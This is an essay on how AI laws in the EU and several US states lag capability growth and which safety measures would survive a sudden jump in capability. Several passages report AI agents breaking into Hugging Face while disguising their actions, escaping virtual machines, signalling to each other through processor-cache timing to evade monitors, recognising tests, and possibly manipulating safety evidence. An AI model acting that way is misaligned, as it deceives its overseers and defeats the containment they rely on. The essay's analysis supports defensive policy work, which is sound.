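In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, governments could easily change its course, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and change is slow and expensive.

The legal scholar Gary Marchant and his colleagues revived the subject in a 2011 book on the pacing problem, their name for the growing gap between emerging technologies and the law. Marchant gave two reasons for the gap. Lawmakers tend to write rules for a technology as it stands at the time, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower.

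Gradual capability growth gives lawmakers a way to resolve Collingridge's dilemma, because it creates a middle period in which the harms are visible but still small. Very fast growth shortens that period, and a sudden jump in capability removes it.

### From first text to force

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no rules specifically for general-purpose models. Negotiators added them later and agreed on the threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023. The act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties only a year later, about eight doublings after negotiators agreed on the threshold. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before the duties began.

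Other parts of the act have been delayed. Most rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review reported that the change entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The rules now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

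California moved faster, but only on its second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024, then signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law took effect three months later.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, less than three months after its introduction. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, the bill took another six months to reach Governor Kathy Hochul. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she signed it in December after agreeing changes with the legislature, but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity". Alston & Bird had expected the original act to take effect on 19 March 2026, but the rewritten act applies from 1 January 2027.

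Illinois wrote its law fastest, partly because it borrowed from the other two states. Its bill, SB 315, began in January 2025 as a technical change to a lending law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. In May 2026 the Senate replaced its text with rules for AI, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

The table counts the waits in doublings of four months each.

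| Law | First text | Signed | Duties begin | Doublings before signing | Doublings from signing to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Apr 2021 | Jun 2024 | Aug 2025; enforcement Aug 2026 | 9.4 | 3.4; 6.4 to enforcement |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | Apr 2021 | Jun 2024 | Dec 2027 | 9.4 | 10.4 |
| California SB 53 | Jan 2025 | Sep 2025 | Jan 2026 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
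| New York RAISE Act | Mar 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jan 2027 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Illinois SB 315, incident reports | May 2026 | Jul 2026 | Jan 2027 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Illinois SB 315, frameworks and audits | May 2026 | Jul 2026 | Jan 2028 | 0.4 | 4.5 |

The first figure for the EU is too high because AI progressed more slowly in 2021 and 2022. At METR's 196-day doubling time since 2019, there were about six doublings during the drafting.

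Illinois will be the first state to require a yearly independent audit of AI developers, but the requirement will not take effect until almost 18 months after Pritzker signed the law. Over that period, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about 22x. If the best model could do a 17-hour task at the signing, the best model when the requirement takes effect could do one lasting more than nine working weeks. The 22x figure depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. METR's slowest estimate gives 7x growth over the same period, and its fastest gives 69x.

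Lawmakers chose much of that delay. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that they moved the date from 2027 to 2028, which adds three doublings. The delay matters little for the published frameworks, which California and New York already require from the same companies. It matters more for the audits. TechNet, an industry group, complained during the debate that no national standards existed for them, and the extra year gives auditors time to develop some.

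### Washington

The United States has no federal law of this kind. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

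During a three-year freeze, the length of tasks AI can complete would double nine times, growing about 500-fold. States could not correct their rules, so Congress would have to. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group for technology companies, replied at the same event that firms need one national standard and that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most.

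The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, dates from 23 July 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its original text would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under her proposal, a state could revise its own law without waiting for Congress.

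*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's new version would also add audit and disclosure duties for AI that helps build its successors. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and any bill the old Congress leaves unfinished has to start again.

### How quickly can a law change?

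Legislatures know that their rules will become outdated, and each of these laws provides a way to update its rules or leaves the details to a body that can act faster.

#### Thresholds that officials can amend

The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold, or add other measures to it, through a delegated act, an amendment that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three more. Once the Commission has a text, revision therefore takes three to six months, or 0.75 to 1.5 doublings at a doubling time of four months.

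The Commission has hardly used this procedure, so the procedure has not delayed it. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, written after Pritzker signed the Illinois law, still gave the European threshold as 10^25, despite the arrival of reasoning models. The Commission can act faster on a single model below the threshold by designating it as a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel, without changing the law.

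The Trump administration delegated even more. Mondaq describes a recent executive order that sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models, under which the director of the National Security Agency sets the compute threshold and could in principle change it in a day. But companies can ignore a voluntary scheme, and a later president can cancel the order, as Trump cancelled his predecessor's.

#### Codes of practice

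The AI Act states its duties for general-purpose models broadly, and companies can show compliance by following a code of practice. Independent experts began work on the code in September 2024. The act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the Commission published the code on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began. The work took a little over nine months, or 2.3 doublings. That was a quarter of the time the act itself took, but it still left companies little notice.

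#### Yearly reviews

California requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. A New York state office must suggest updates from January 2028. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* calls for the first such report by January 2029, seven and a half doublings after Governor Pritzker signed it.

These reviews can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass. New York's rewritten RAISE Act appeared on 8 January 2026 and Hochul signed it 78 days later, on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. That is less than one doubling, but it is close to a best case because the governor and legislature had already settled the main changes. Suppose a flaw in the law becomes apparent on 2 January 2028, just after a yearly report. If lawmakers wait for the next report and then need another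 78 days, the correction arrives after 3.6 doublings, or growth of about 12x. Lawmakers could act sooner, but the yearly report is the only prompt the act guarantees.

#### Duties tied to a company's own framework

Companies can revise their own safety rules fastest. New York's law requires a large developer to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The company must review the framework at least once a year and can change it at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

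Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy four times between February and July 2026, while Congress and the states together produced one new frontier law and one rewrite. But a company can weaken its framework as quickly as it can strengthen it. If New York's law had been in force when Anthropic dropped its 4x test interval and 6x buffer, Anthropic would have had to explain the change but could still have made it. Similarly, Illinois' auditors will have to report whether a developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, but the act does not require them to assess whether the developer tests often enough to catch a jump in capability.

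#### Incident reports

New York and Illinois require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to believe one has occurred, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. California allows 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. All three deadlines are far shorter than the time AI capabilities take to double.

The definition is much narrower than the phrase suggests. In New York and Illinois, an incident counts if someone dies or is injured because of stolen model weights or a model out of control. It also counts if a catastrophic risk causes harm, with "catastrophic" meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Without such harm, an incident counts only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows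 a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack might have qualified as a reportable incident because some agents disguised their actions, but a company lawyer could reasonably have argued that it did not. A 72-hour reporting deadline would also have done little to help, because OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July. Its report would have reached officials by 23 July, after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

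New York and Illinois also require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. This could give earlier warning, because officials would see a step of about 1.7x at a time instead of waiting for a public release. The summaries cover only the assessments a company has chosen to make, so they tell the state nothing about a new model the company has not tested.

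### Rules for a level and rules for a duty

Some legal rules set a threshold, such as 10^26 operations. Others impose a duty regardless of a model's capabilities, such as publishing a risk assessment before release. Thresholds become outdated sooner than these duties as the technology changes.

The American threshold of 10^26 first appeared in the executive order of October 2023, and all three states copied it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a 2023 model trained at that threshold with about a hundredth of the compute by January 2028, when Illinois' audits begin. More models also exceed the threshold each year as spending grows. Mondaq cites projections of about 30 models above it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in 2026.

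A duty to report before each release requires more reports as releases become more frequent, without any change to the law. A developer that releases a model every month has to publish twelve reports a year. Rules on a fixed schedule, such as the yearly framework review, don't adjust this way.

However, each of these duties applies only to developers that meet a threshold. New York originally defined its "large" developers by compute, then replaced that test with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A revenue test is easier to check, and it should go out of date slowly because it doesn't depend on how models are trained. But it uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a start-up that first passes $500 million in 2027 does not become a large developer until January 2028. A start-up that builds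 a very capable model before it earns much may avoid the heavier duties altogether.

### The case for slow law

There is a good argument that lawmakers should take their time. If a legislature had written Anthropic's first policy into law in 2023, every developer would have had to keep the 6x safety buffer that Anthropic dropped a year later, and companies might have spent years on a test that did not work.

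Other early rules have aged badly. The AI Act's first draft overlooked the models that now matter most. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before the original had taken effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC thought the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements. People can see the replacement as correcting a mistake in time or as removing protections before companies had to comply with them.

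Delay helps only if somebody uses it to learn, but when a law has a long wait before it takes effect, legislators have often fixed the text before the wait begins. In Illinois, for example, auditors will begin in 2028 under rules from 2026. A slow legislature is also slow to correct its mistakes. Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. For AI, this favours simple duties that start early, with details that officials can change, over detailed rules that start late.

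The revisions so far give some reason to doubt that making laws easier to revise would make them stronger. The Omnibus, New York's rewrite and Illinois' amendments all postponed duties. In each case, companies and officials wanted more time to prepare, and none of the changes responded to models becoming more capable than lawmakers had assumed.

### What the laws could do after a jump

After a 100x jump, no legislature could pass a law before the model was in use, so governments could use only the powers already in force. The Commission has the strongest. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test a general-purpose model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. But withdrawal affects what a company sells in Europe, and would do little about a model that the company uses only for its own research. Illinois can fine a developer, but its act includes no power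 to take a model off the market. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, an American business group, wants the federal government to have authority to halt dangerous deployments. After an extreme jump, even officials with that authority could not keep up with the system they were trying to stop.

Current laws can cope better with a small jump of up to 4x. A covered developer would still have to assess and report on the new model before releasing it, and a state could learn of it earlier through the quarterly summaries. The jump would put the fixed thresholds about eight months out of date, and they have already gone longer than that without revision. If the jump revealed a gap in the law, 78 days, the time New York took, would be enough to close it before ordinary growth added another 4x. The Omnibus took just over eight months, so at that pace Europe would close the gap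 at about the time the next 4x arrived.

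## Measures that keep working after a jump

After a large jump, a company is in the same position as a government: it can use only what it already has. A safety measure should keep working if it meets three conditions:

- It was in place before the jump.
- It works even if nobody has measured the new capability.
- It does not need a person or a weaker AI system to understand a stronger one.

Periodic testing depends on measurement, iterative alignment depends on a weaker system judging a stronger one, and staged deployment depends on early users discovering what a system can do.

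Most measures that meet all three conditions are barriers, which limit what a system or its users can do regardless of their abilities. A barrier has no alarm level, so the jump tolerance formula does not apply to it directly. It fails if a system or user is capable enough to get past it, and developers have to choose its strength before they know how capable those systems and users will be.

### Securing the weights

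Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. RAND defines five security levels for protecting weights against theft, based on the attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 3 criminal gangs and insiders, Level 4 the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and Level 5 those states' top-priority operations.

A developer can secure a model without knowing what it can do, so a fixed high level of security can keep working after a jump in capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends roughly Level 4 security for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, or that could greatly speed up research. Security under that policy rises only when a model reaches a threshold, so a developer that wanted protection from jumps would have to reach Level 4 earlier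 and stay there. RAND considers Level 5 unattainable at present.

Some protection comes from physical limits. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, and the computers holding it can send out only one megabyte per second. Copying the whole model would take more than eleven days. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would still need almost three days, which gives monitors time to notice the theft. This works best in research clusters, since computers that serve millions of customers have to send out far more data.

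A large jump can still defeat weight security. If a rival's model suddenly improves at hacking, thieves may be able to use it to steal weights. A developer's own model may also work inside the company, with access that an outside attacker lacks. Anthropic's recommendations cover employees up to the chief executive, but an AI system that does much of the company's engineering would be harder to restrict than an employee. Weight security also doesn't stop customers from misusing a model through the normal product.

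If growth is gradual, the developer will have paid early for security it would have needed anyway. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), but expected safeguards for higher levels to be harder. Before its next training run, it moved more than 100 additional employees into safety and security work and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

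### Training without the internet

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI cut all frontier training off from the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the replacement as an "offline world" of stored web pages. Agents can still use browsers and run code, but they can communicate only with agents they are permitted to contact. The rule covers every frontier run, so it does not depend on a forecast of a model's abilities like the one that failed in July.

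OpenAI contains its models with sandboxes that limit what a model may do on its computer, virtual machines that separate that computer from the hardware underneath, and network barriers that cut off the whole cluster. If three such layers each stop 99% of escape attempts and fail independently, one attempt in a million gets through. If a much stronger model can beat each layer half the time, one attempt in eight gets through. The layers may also share a flaw, in which case more attempts would get through.

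OpenAI's own attack teams found such flaws. Some agents escaped from their virtual machines. Others communicated by changing what was in a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, and timing how long the data took to load. A fast load could stand for a one and a slow load for a zero. OpenAI reported and fixed flaws in several virtual machine programs, and taught its monitors to look for agents trying to collaborate. It concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone".

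Isolation backed by monitoring would probably hold after a small jump, but nobody knows whether it would hold after a large one. It also lasts only until someone wants to use the model. Employees have to read its output, and a system that could manipulate people, as Yudkowsky fears, could do so through that output without a network connection. Isolation gives staff time to examine a model safely, but if they then release it because it looks harmless, they are relying on measurement again.

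OpenAI says that training and most evaluation do not need the live internet, but that moving work into secure environments caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move. The burden continues for as long as the isolation does. OpenAI plans to keep training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not said which safeguards would be enough.

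### Approval before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

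The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main parts of the plan. Developers should clean their training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in a task, and block further training if a model recognises tests more often than a set limit. Automatic graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because training could then teach the model to hide its intentions. Developers should also use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own sandboxes, and store records where agents can't change them.

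Several senior managers would review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that the managers in charge of the run would be held accountable for the case in their performance reviews. If three reviewers work independently and each has an even chance of noticing a flaw, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time, but the extra reviewers add nothing if all three rely on the same mistaken forecast.

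#### Can a case cover abilities nobody forecast?

Whether a safety argument still holds after a jump in capability depends on what it rests on. A developer might argue that a model is safe because it can't write working attack code. An unforecast jump in hacking ability would make that argument false without anyone noticing. If the developer instead argues that nothing the model writes can reach a machine outside the cluster, the claim isn't about the model's skill, so it remains true after a jump as long as the barriers hold.

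Developers tend to start with the weaker argument, which is based on what models can't do. Anthropic expects the first safety arguments against AI sabotage to be fairly simple and to rely heavily on such inability. It would add restrictions, monitoring and evidence about a model's inclinations as the risk became harder to rule out. This order makes sense if capabilities grow gradually, but a developer preparing for a jump would have to start with the restrictions and monitoring.

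A safety case can also state how far it applies. A developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate for a model up to 4x beyond the last one, and set training to stop automatically if quick tests show a larger gain. It would then need to measure only general progress, not the particular skill that nobody had foreseen. This would not help if one narrow skill jumped while general ability stayed on trend.

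OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not pretraining or deployment. Starting with reinforcement learning is reasonable because a model in pretraining only predicts text and takes no actions. The developer can also examine the pretrained model before writing the case. Amodei would go further and require a risk assessment before training any new frontier model and again before deploying it internally. By November OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to customers.

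OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the guidelines would be enough but thought that fully adopting them would put developers "miles ahead" of where they were. After an extreme jump, a safety case would be nearly worthless. Anthropic warns that by then AI systems may do much of the research behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence.

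If growth proves gradual, the cost is staff time and slower releases.

### Limits on compute, and halts

In 2025 researchers at MIRI proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Countries would cap the compute used in training, track AI chips to check compliance, and ban research towards superintelligence. Such a cap meets all three conditions. It is also the only measure here that could prevent an extreme jump, if the jump needs more compute than the cap allows.

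Better algorithms would continue to raise effective compute under a cap, unless the agreement also stopped the research behind them:

| Yearly gain from algorithms alone | Time to grow 4x | Time to grow 100x |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 15 months | 4.2 years |
| 9x | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |

These times are probably too short if the cap also covers experiments, since researchers need compute to find better methods. They are too long if someone finds another technique like those behind the reasoning models, which were worth about 10x. MIRI's researchers therefore included a ban on research in their proposal. The ban is the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily tell what a small group is working on with a few of them. The researchers accept that changes in how developers build AI could make the proposal less effective.

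Ending a halt is also risky. Suppose developers stop scaling up for two years while the supply of chips and the efficiency of algorithms each grow 3x a year. The first unrestricted run afterwards could use 81x the effective compute of the last one, which is nearly a large jump. An agreement would therefore need to raise the cap in small steps.

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so great. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In an essay reported by WPXI, he wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By that estimate, if only American companies halted, Chinese companies would catch up within about a year. His objection is weaker against an agreement that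 includes China, such as the one MIRI's researchers propose.

#### A limit on loss

Developers are now discussing limits that would rise as safeguards improve. In November, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI also wants to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, even if alignment succeeds.

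OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, another way of expressing a model's loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's internal measurements so that others can begin to compare. Developers can forecast loss before a training run, so a limit on it could stop the run before it starts. Limits based on tests of dangerous skills apply only once a model has those skills.

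Perplexity also has serious weaknesses. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, which Pachocki acknowledged, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed the main advance of 2024. The lowest possible loss is also unknown, so the same fall in loss could be a moderate surprise or a very big one. Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.80 to 0.75 and the scaling exponent is 0.1, as in the earlier example. The fall equals about a 6x gain in effective compute if the lowest possible loss is 0.5, and about 18x if it is 0.6.

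Even so, perplexity has an advantage over raw compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a count of operations doesn't show.

If growth proves gradual, a long halt has the greatest drawbacks of any measure. People would wait longer for new medicines and other benefits, and governments would have built an unnecessary inspection system. A halt would also fail if the missing ingredient for an extreme jump needed little compute.

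### Defences outside the laboratory

Some defences make an attack harder whichever model the attacker uses. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. If a new model suddenly gave much better advice about making a known virus, the attacker would still have to get the DNA. The need for laboratory skill is another obstacle, as the biology trial showed.

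Screening orders is far more useful against known weapons than new ones, because a new design might match nothing on the list. Anthropic's policy has separate thresholds for AI that helps people with basic training make known kinds of weapon and for AI that stands in for the rare experts who could design new ones. For new weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes and recommend early detection and response measures to policymakers. Customers can also avoid screening by using suppliers that don't do it. Screening costs little per order and is worth having even if AI progress is slow.

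Faster software patching protects against hackers in a similar way. The number of known flaws that attackers can still use is roughly:

**open flaws = flaws found per month × months until users install the repair**

If researchers find ten serious software flaws a month and users take six months to install each patch, about 60 flaws are unpatched at any time. A model that finds flaws ten times as fast would raise that number to 600. To get back to 60, users would have to install patches within about 18 days. People can build systems for rapid updates before any jump, without knowing which flaws a future model will find.

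Developers can also give defenders a new model first, as Anthropic did with the restricted release of Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. This measure depends on the developer recognising the jump and holding the model back.

After a 100x jump, screening and patching would still reduce the damage, though attackers might find new weapons or more flaws than anyone could repair. After an extreme jump, neither measure would contain an AI system that could choose among many kinds of attack.

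### Making the existing rules tougher

Developers could also keep their tests and thresholds but leave more margin for unexpected jumps. If they pause training once the alarm is triggered, the response term in the jump tolerance formula is zero. Suppose the buffer is 16x, tests run after every 2x rise, and training stops during testing. The tolerance is then log₂(16) − 1 = 3 doublings, or 8x. The table applies the same calculation to other changes to Anthropic's 2023 rules, assuming each round of tests takes a month.

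| Buffer | Tests after every | Training during tests | Tolerance at 9x growth a year | Tolerance at 81x growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | 4x | Continues | 1.25x | 1.04x |
| 6x | 4x | Stops | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| 6x | 2x | Continues | 2.5x | 2.1x |
| 6x | 2x | Stops | 3x | 3x |
| 16x | 4x | Continues | 3.3x | 2.8x |
| 16x | 2x | Stops | 8x | 8x |
| 200x | 2x | Stops | 100x | 100x |

If training stops for tests after every 2x rise, a 16x buffer would withstand a small jump with some margin left. A large jump would need a 200x buffer. At growth of 9x a year, the alarm for that buffer would have to sound about two years and five months before the danger.

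All these figures assume that training pauses while safeguards are built. If training continued during those six months, the 8x tolerance would fall to about 2.7x at 9x growth a year and disappear at 81x growth a year.

Stopping every 2x has a price. At 9x a year a doubling takes about 3.8 months, so a month of testing after each one would take up a fifth of the calendar. At 81x it would take up about a third. Smaller scale-ups also mean more training runs. If each model is *s* times larger than the last and the developer trains each from scratch, the whole series costs about *s*/(*s* − 1) times as much as its largest run:

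| Each model larger than the last by | Compute for the whole series, compared with the largest run |
|---|---|
| 10x | 1.1 times |
| 4x | 1.3 times |
| 2x | 2 times |

This is less than it may appear, since developers spend most of their research compute on experiments.

Smaller scale-ups help most with abilities that appear at a certain model size, because the developer finds them in a model only slightly past that size. They don't limit gains from a new training method. A developer could avoid combining the two kinds of gain by never introducing a major new method and a larger size in the same training run. A method that gives a 10x improvement would then produce a 10x jump, rather than a 40x jump when combined with a 4x scale-up.

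### Paying before the evidence

The main objection to these measures is that someone has to pay for them before a danger is visible. If capabilities grow gradually, the evidence will arrive in time and the early spending will have been unnecessary, and nobody can prove beforehand that a jump is coming. A company that acts alone also falls behind its rivals. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards.

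One reply is that gradual growth has already produced evidence that has persuaded few people, as Anthropic found with its ambiguous test results. This counts against waiting for clear warnings. It also counts against the most demanding measures, because governments that did not act on ambiguous evidence are unlikely to agree to a halt with less evidence.

Isolation is a more encouraging example. OpenAI adopted it within months of the Hugging Face attack and kept it after training resumed. The attack that persuaded the company did limited harm. Gradual growth may produce more such incidents, but a large jump could make the first one far worse.

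The objection also treats measures with small and large downsides alike. Faster patching and DNA screening are useful against today's attackers, and a developer that expects to need Level 4 security in two years loses little by building it now, so these measures don't need proof that a jump is coming. Governments could also prepare for a halt without stopping anything, by keeping records of where AI chips are and agreeing in advance what would trigger a halt. These preparations would shorten the response if evidence of a jump appeared, but the response would still come too late for a jump that gave no warning.

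Shared rules would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of delaying. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Amodei argues that voluntary action will not be enough and that governments must make the requirements mandatory. Critics reply that stricter regulation could restrict competition and give established companies more influence over industry standards. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, WPXI reported, but one day's trading less than two weeks after the company joined the stock market is weak evidence that investors don't punish delays.

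### How far each measure holds

| Measure | Small jump (up to 4x) | Large jump (about 100x) | Extreme jump | Cost if growth proves gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security at about RAND Level 4 | Holds | Doubtful if attackers gain the same hacking skills | Fails | High, but mostly spending that would have come later |
| Offline training | Probably holds, with monitoring | Unknown | Fails | Continuing delays to research |
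| Safety case before training | Holds if it rests on barriers and sets a stopping point | Holds only as long as the barriers do | Fails | Staff time and slower releases |
| Compute cap with limits on research | Holds | Holds unless a new method needs little compute | Prevents it unless the jump needs little compute | Very high |
| DNA synthesis screening | Holds for known sequences | Weak against new designs | Fails | Low |
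| Faster software patching | Reduces harm | Reduces harm, but repairs may fall behind | Fails | Low, and useful anyway |
| 16x buffer, tests every 2x, training stopped during tests and after an alarm | Holds if someone can measure the buffer | Fails in the worst case | Fails | About a fifth of the calendar, and up to twice the compute for training runs |
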